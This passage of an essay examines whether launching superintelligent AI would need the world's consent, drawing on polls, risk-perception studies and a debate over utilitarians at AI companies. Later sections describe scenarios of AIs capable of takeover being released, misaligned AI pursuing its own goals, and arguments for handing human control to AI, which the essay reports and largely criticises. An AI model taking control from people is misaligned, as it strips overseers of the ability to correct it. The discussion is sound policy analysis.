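Majorities often impose risks on minorities, for example when they raise a speed limit or approve a nuclear power station. The minority has not strictly consented, but we accept this because the outvoted usually share in the benefits, keep certain rights whatever the vote, and may win a later vote. After a failed launch, there would be no later vote. The majority would also be risking its own lives, though, which gives it more reason to be careful than a majority that votes to put a dangerous factory in someone else's town.

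Everyone would face the same danger, but some people might benefit more than others. Voters who are old or ill have more to gain from an early launch than healthy young people, and voters in rich countries may expect to receive new treatments first. A vote could therefore let one group risk another group's lives for its own benefit. Requiring a majority within each large region or age group would reduce this problem, though it would also give more groups a veto.

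Parents can consent to medical treatment for their children, but only for the child's benefit. If a study offers a child no direct benefit, American rules normally allow researchers to expose that child to no more than slightly above minimal risk, even with the parents' permission. By this standard, parents could vote for a launch on behalf of a child with a fatal disease, but for a healthy child, who is very likely to survive a ten-year delay, they would usually have to vote to wait while the risk was still falling.

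People not yet born can't consent or refuse. On a person-affecting view, extinction does no wrong to people who never come to exist, so nobody's consent is missing. But a launch could also leave humanity alive under a permanent tyranny, and the people born into it would have good reason to complain. Present voters can act for them only as trustees, who are expected to take fewer risks with other people's money than they might with their own. Häggström's argument from consent relies only on people alive today. He has come to regard arguments about the distant future as "an impractical detour", because a launch might kill everyone alive within a few years.

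### Risks that nobody asks permission for

The blog post *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that imposing a risk of death on others can't be wrong in itself, because we do it every day without asking their permission. Driving to work may kill a pedestrian, and a conversation may pass on the flu. Anyone who objects to AI because it might kill people therefore has to argue about the size of the risk.

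Häggström accepts that some risks are too small to need anyone's permission. He wouldn't object to a traffic manoeuvre, or a new AI model, with a one in 10^30 chance of causing disaster. He is much less sure about one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would mean 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He won't declare such a risk forbidden on this calculation alone, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to strange results elsewhere in decision theory.

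The Compton threshold, about three in a million, is an ordinary risk for each person separately. But the United States has about one road death a year for every 6,000 licensed drivers, so a company that took this risk once with everyone's lives would cause as many expected deaths as 150 million American drivers do in a year. Drivers also endanger one another, and all of them gain from being allowed to drive. Hansson has argued that a risk can be fair without individual consent if it is part of a system like this, which benefits everyone exposed. A company that endangers the whole world for its own profit is not part of such a system.

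Consent would still be necessary even if the limit were low enough to make the danger trivial. Someone has to judge whether a system meets the limit, and since nobody can demonstrate a risk of three in a million, people would be consenting to that judgement as much as to the risk. Häggström also points out that a successful launch would disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, which even someone certain to survive could object to.

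Permission for one system doesn't extend to the next, either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson introduced the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development. He put his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each release, because 35 releases that each carried a 2% risk would more likely than not end in extinction.

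### What people say they want

Aaronson's figure is one person's opinion. Pollsters more often ask how large people think the risk is, or whether they want AI development to slow down, than how much risk they would accept.

Two American polls from 2025 and two from 2023 show how much people's answers depend on the question. The Future of Life Institute ran one of the 2025 polls, and Gallup ran the other with the Special Competitive Studies Project. The polling company YouGov and the research group Rethink Priorities ran the 2023 polls, just after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

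| Pollster | Date | Adults asked | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | September to October 2025 | 2,000 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% said not until it is proved safe and controllable, or never; 5% wanted fast, unregulated development |
| Gallup | April to May 2025 | 3,128 | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security | 80% wanted rules even if AI developed more slowly |
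| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 | A six-month pause on some AI development | 69% in favour |
| Rethink Priorities | April 2023 | 2,444 | A pause on some AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |

The Future of Life Institute's poll comes closest to measuring consent, and its result counts against a company that wants to go ahead now. The institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a similar ban, so there is reason for some suspicion about the poll's wording. The poll's 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want one until there is proof of safety, and it doesn't show what the second group would accept as proof. Gallup's larger majority supports something much weaker than a ban. The two 2023 polls, taken in the same month on nearly the same proposal, differ by 18 percentage points. All four polls questioned only Americans, so they can't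 show what most of the world wants.

Estimating a risk is different from accepting it, though people sometimes confuse the two. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or higher. Many of them presumably still work on AI, but this doesn't mean they accept that risk. Some may think their work reduces it, or that the technology will arrive whatever they do. In the same survey, 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

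Opinions about the danger can also change quickly. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, tracked predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus after the release of ChatGPT. Between November 2022 and July 2023, the typical forecast for the date of an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, moved from 2050 to 2038. The number of forecasters meanwhile grew from 93 to 121, so new participants may explain part of the change. A public that agreed to a risk might well change its mind within months, which is a reason to seek consent again before each major step.

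### Why answers about tiny risks are hard to read

If a pollster asked people whether they would accept a three-in-a-million chance of extinction, the answers would be hard to interpret, because people are bad at telling very small probabilities apart. In 2001 Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman described a chemical plant to several groups of people. They told one group that the chance of a fatal accident was one in 100,000, another that it was one in a million, and another that it was one in ten million. The groups rated the plant about equally dangerous, despite a hundredfold difference in risk. People became more sensitive to the difference only when the researchers gave them detailed comparisons with more familiar risks.

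The way a probability is expressed also affects how people judge a risk. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as more dangerous than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. The effect was far larger in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on extinction from AI, where the public gave much lower estimates in odds than in percentages.

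An average can also hide two opposite reactions. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey ran experiments in 1993 in which people could buy insurance against an unlikely loss. Some offered nothing, as if the loss could not happen, while others offered much more than the expected loss. If a survey on extinction produced the same split, the average would be far from almost everyone's answer.

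People also judge a risk by more than its probability. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that the public accepts risks about a thousand times larger when they are voluntary, as in skiing, than when others impose them. Psychologists later attributed much of that difference to dread and to the possibility of a great disaster. The risk from AI is imposed, dreaded and potentially disastrous. Someone who refuses a three-in-a-million risk from an AI company but accepts a larger one when skiing therefore isn't necessarily confused, since she may be objecting to the company's right to decide.

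Officials also cannot dismiss public concern as ignorance. The public has long ranked nuclear power as much more dangerous than experts do, but Mandel finds no such gap for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 study, 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of extinction risk from AI that was close to the AI specialists' median. Mandel adds that nobody knows why the two groups agree, and the graduates' figure has the same weakness as any answer given in percentages.

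A poll on the Compton threshold would probably get very different answers if it described the risk as "nine days of driving" than if it described it as "25,000 expected deaths", though both are accurate. Voters are better placed to answer questions that don't require them to judge a tiny probability, such as whether companies should have to prove safety before they build, or who should check the proof. A smaller group of citizens, chosen at random and given weeks to question experts on both sides, could then consider the threshold itself.

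### The charge against utilitarians

Voters' consent would mean little if the people building AI were ready to override it. In *Suicidal Compassion*, an essay published in AI Frontiers in September 2026, Dan Hendrycks argues that utilitarians at AI companies pose this danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and is the lead author of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

Hendrycks criticises total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. If AIs can be sentient, there could be far more of them than people, and each might get more happiness from the same resources. A strict utilitarian would then have reason to give them nearly all resources. Philosophers call such a being a "utility monster" and have long discussed it as an objection to utilitarianism. Hendrycks notes that Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary"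 and considered a compromise in which AIs get 99.99% of resources and humans get the rest.

Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction. He worries about what they would do if they had to choose between guaranteed human survival and a chance of an enormous number of happy AIs. If the public voted to keep humans in control of society, a utilitarian who thinks AIs would govern better might see this as a terrible loss for the future and release AIs capable of taking over, accepting some risk that humanity dies out.

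The argument about what utilitarianism could recommend is sound, but the evidence about the people is thin. Much of it is about ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and about who married or lived with whom, which reveals little about anyone's moral beliefs. The only figures are guesses by the researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally better than us, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. Simpler motives are probably more common. Testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, lists the desire for money and the belief that somebody else will build the AI anyway before it mentions people in the industry who want AI to replace humanity.

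Most utilitarians also have a strong reason to be careful. A misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals it happened to have, and nothing suggests that these would include happiness for humans or machines. The charge is most serious for an AI that adopts utilitarian values, because its developers could count that as successful alignment even if people lost control.

Hendrycks also points out that some definitions of existential risk don't count human extinction if AIs survive us. Researchers at Bostrom's former institute in Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans in particular. If happy AIs replaced us, that would be a disaster only in the second sense. Under the first definition, a developer could meet a limit of three in a million while expecting humanity to disappear, so any law that sets a limit should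 refer to humans explicitly.

Hendrycks's proposed remedy is less convincing. He wants the government eventually to block the influence of utilitarian "insider threats", but officials would have to judge employees by their moral beliefs, and those with the most extreme views could hide them. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any launch would be better, and would also stop a developer who was merely greedy. Hendrycks also recommends that AIs follow Eigenism, a theory that we should care more about those more closely connected to us. This protects humanity against replacement by AIs, but it could also justify giving little weight to foreigners, who make up most of the people whose consent a launch would need.

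### Answers from people he criticises

Dario Amodei, whom Hendrycks names, rejected a similar accusation in November. Axios had reported that rival executives were criticising a common view inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that Amodei denied wanting to give up human control, and finds the denial consistent with his earlier public statements. But Mowshowitz also argues that the companies have no workable plan for controlling superintelligence, so the only real alternative to handing over control is not to build it.

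Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks one can fairly infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. He also repeats an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports a handover. That is far above Critch's 10%, but the two figures don't conflict, because someone can want AI to govern and still want humans to survive.

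Matthew Adelstein, another of those Hendrycks criticises, does favour handing control to AIs that reflect carefully on moral questions. But two months before Hendrycks's essay, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), he called the danger that misaligned AI would destroy humanity "certainly a serious risk", while arguing that other things matter too. An essay from Forethought, a research group where Adelstein has worked, makes the most direct case against requiring democratic consent. It argues that what matters may be the quality of decisions, not who makes them, and that the interests of vast numbers of future beings could outweigh the harm of taking power from humans. People could still keep nearby resources and a say in the decisions they care about most.

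This reply addresses the issue directly, but it assumes that someone can tell when an AI's decisions are better than ours. If people can't check that, they would have to trust the AI's developers, whose authority is in dispute. A mistake would also be hard to undo, because the people who noticed it would no longer have the power to correct it.

The philosopher Émile Torres expects the conflict to begin with a milder step, granting AIs moral standing. In *The Profoundly Dangerous Intersection of AI Welfare and Utilitarian Ethics*, Torres (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies could persuade governments to do this, which would give officials an excuse to neglect human needs. Moral standing need not include a vote, and if AIs can suffer, we should care about that. But if AIs did get votes, a company able to make a billion copies of its model could create its own majority. Anyone planning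 to ask the world's permission would therefore have to decide first who counts as a voter.
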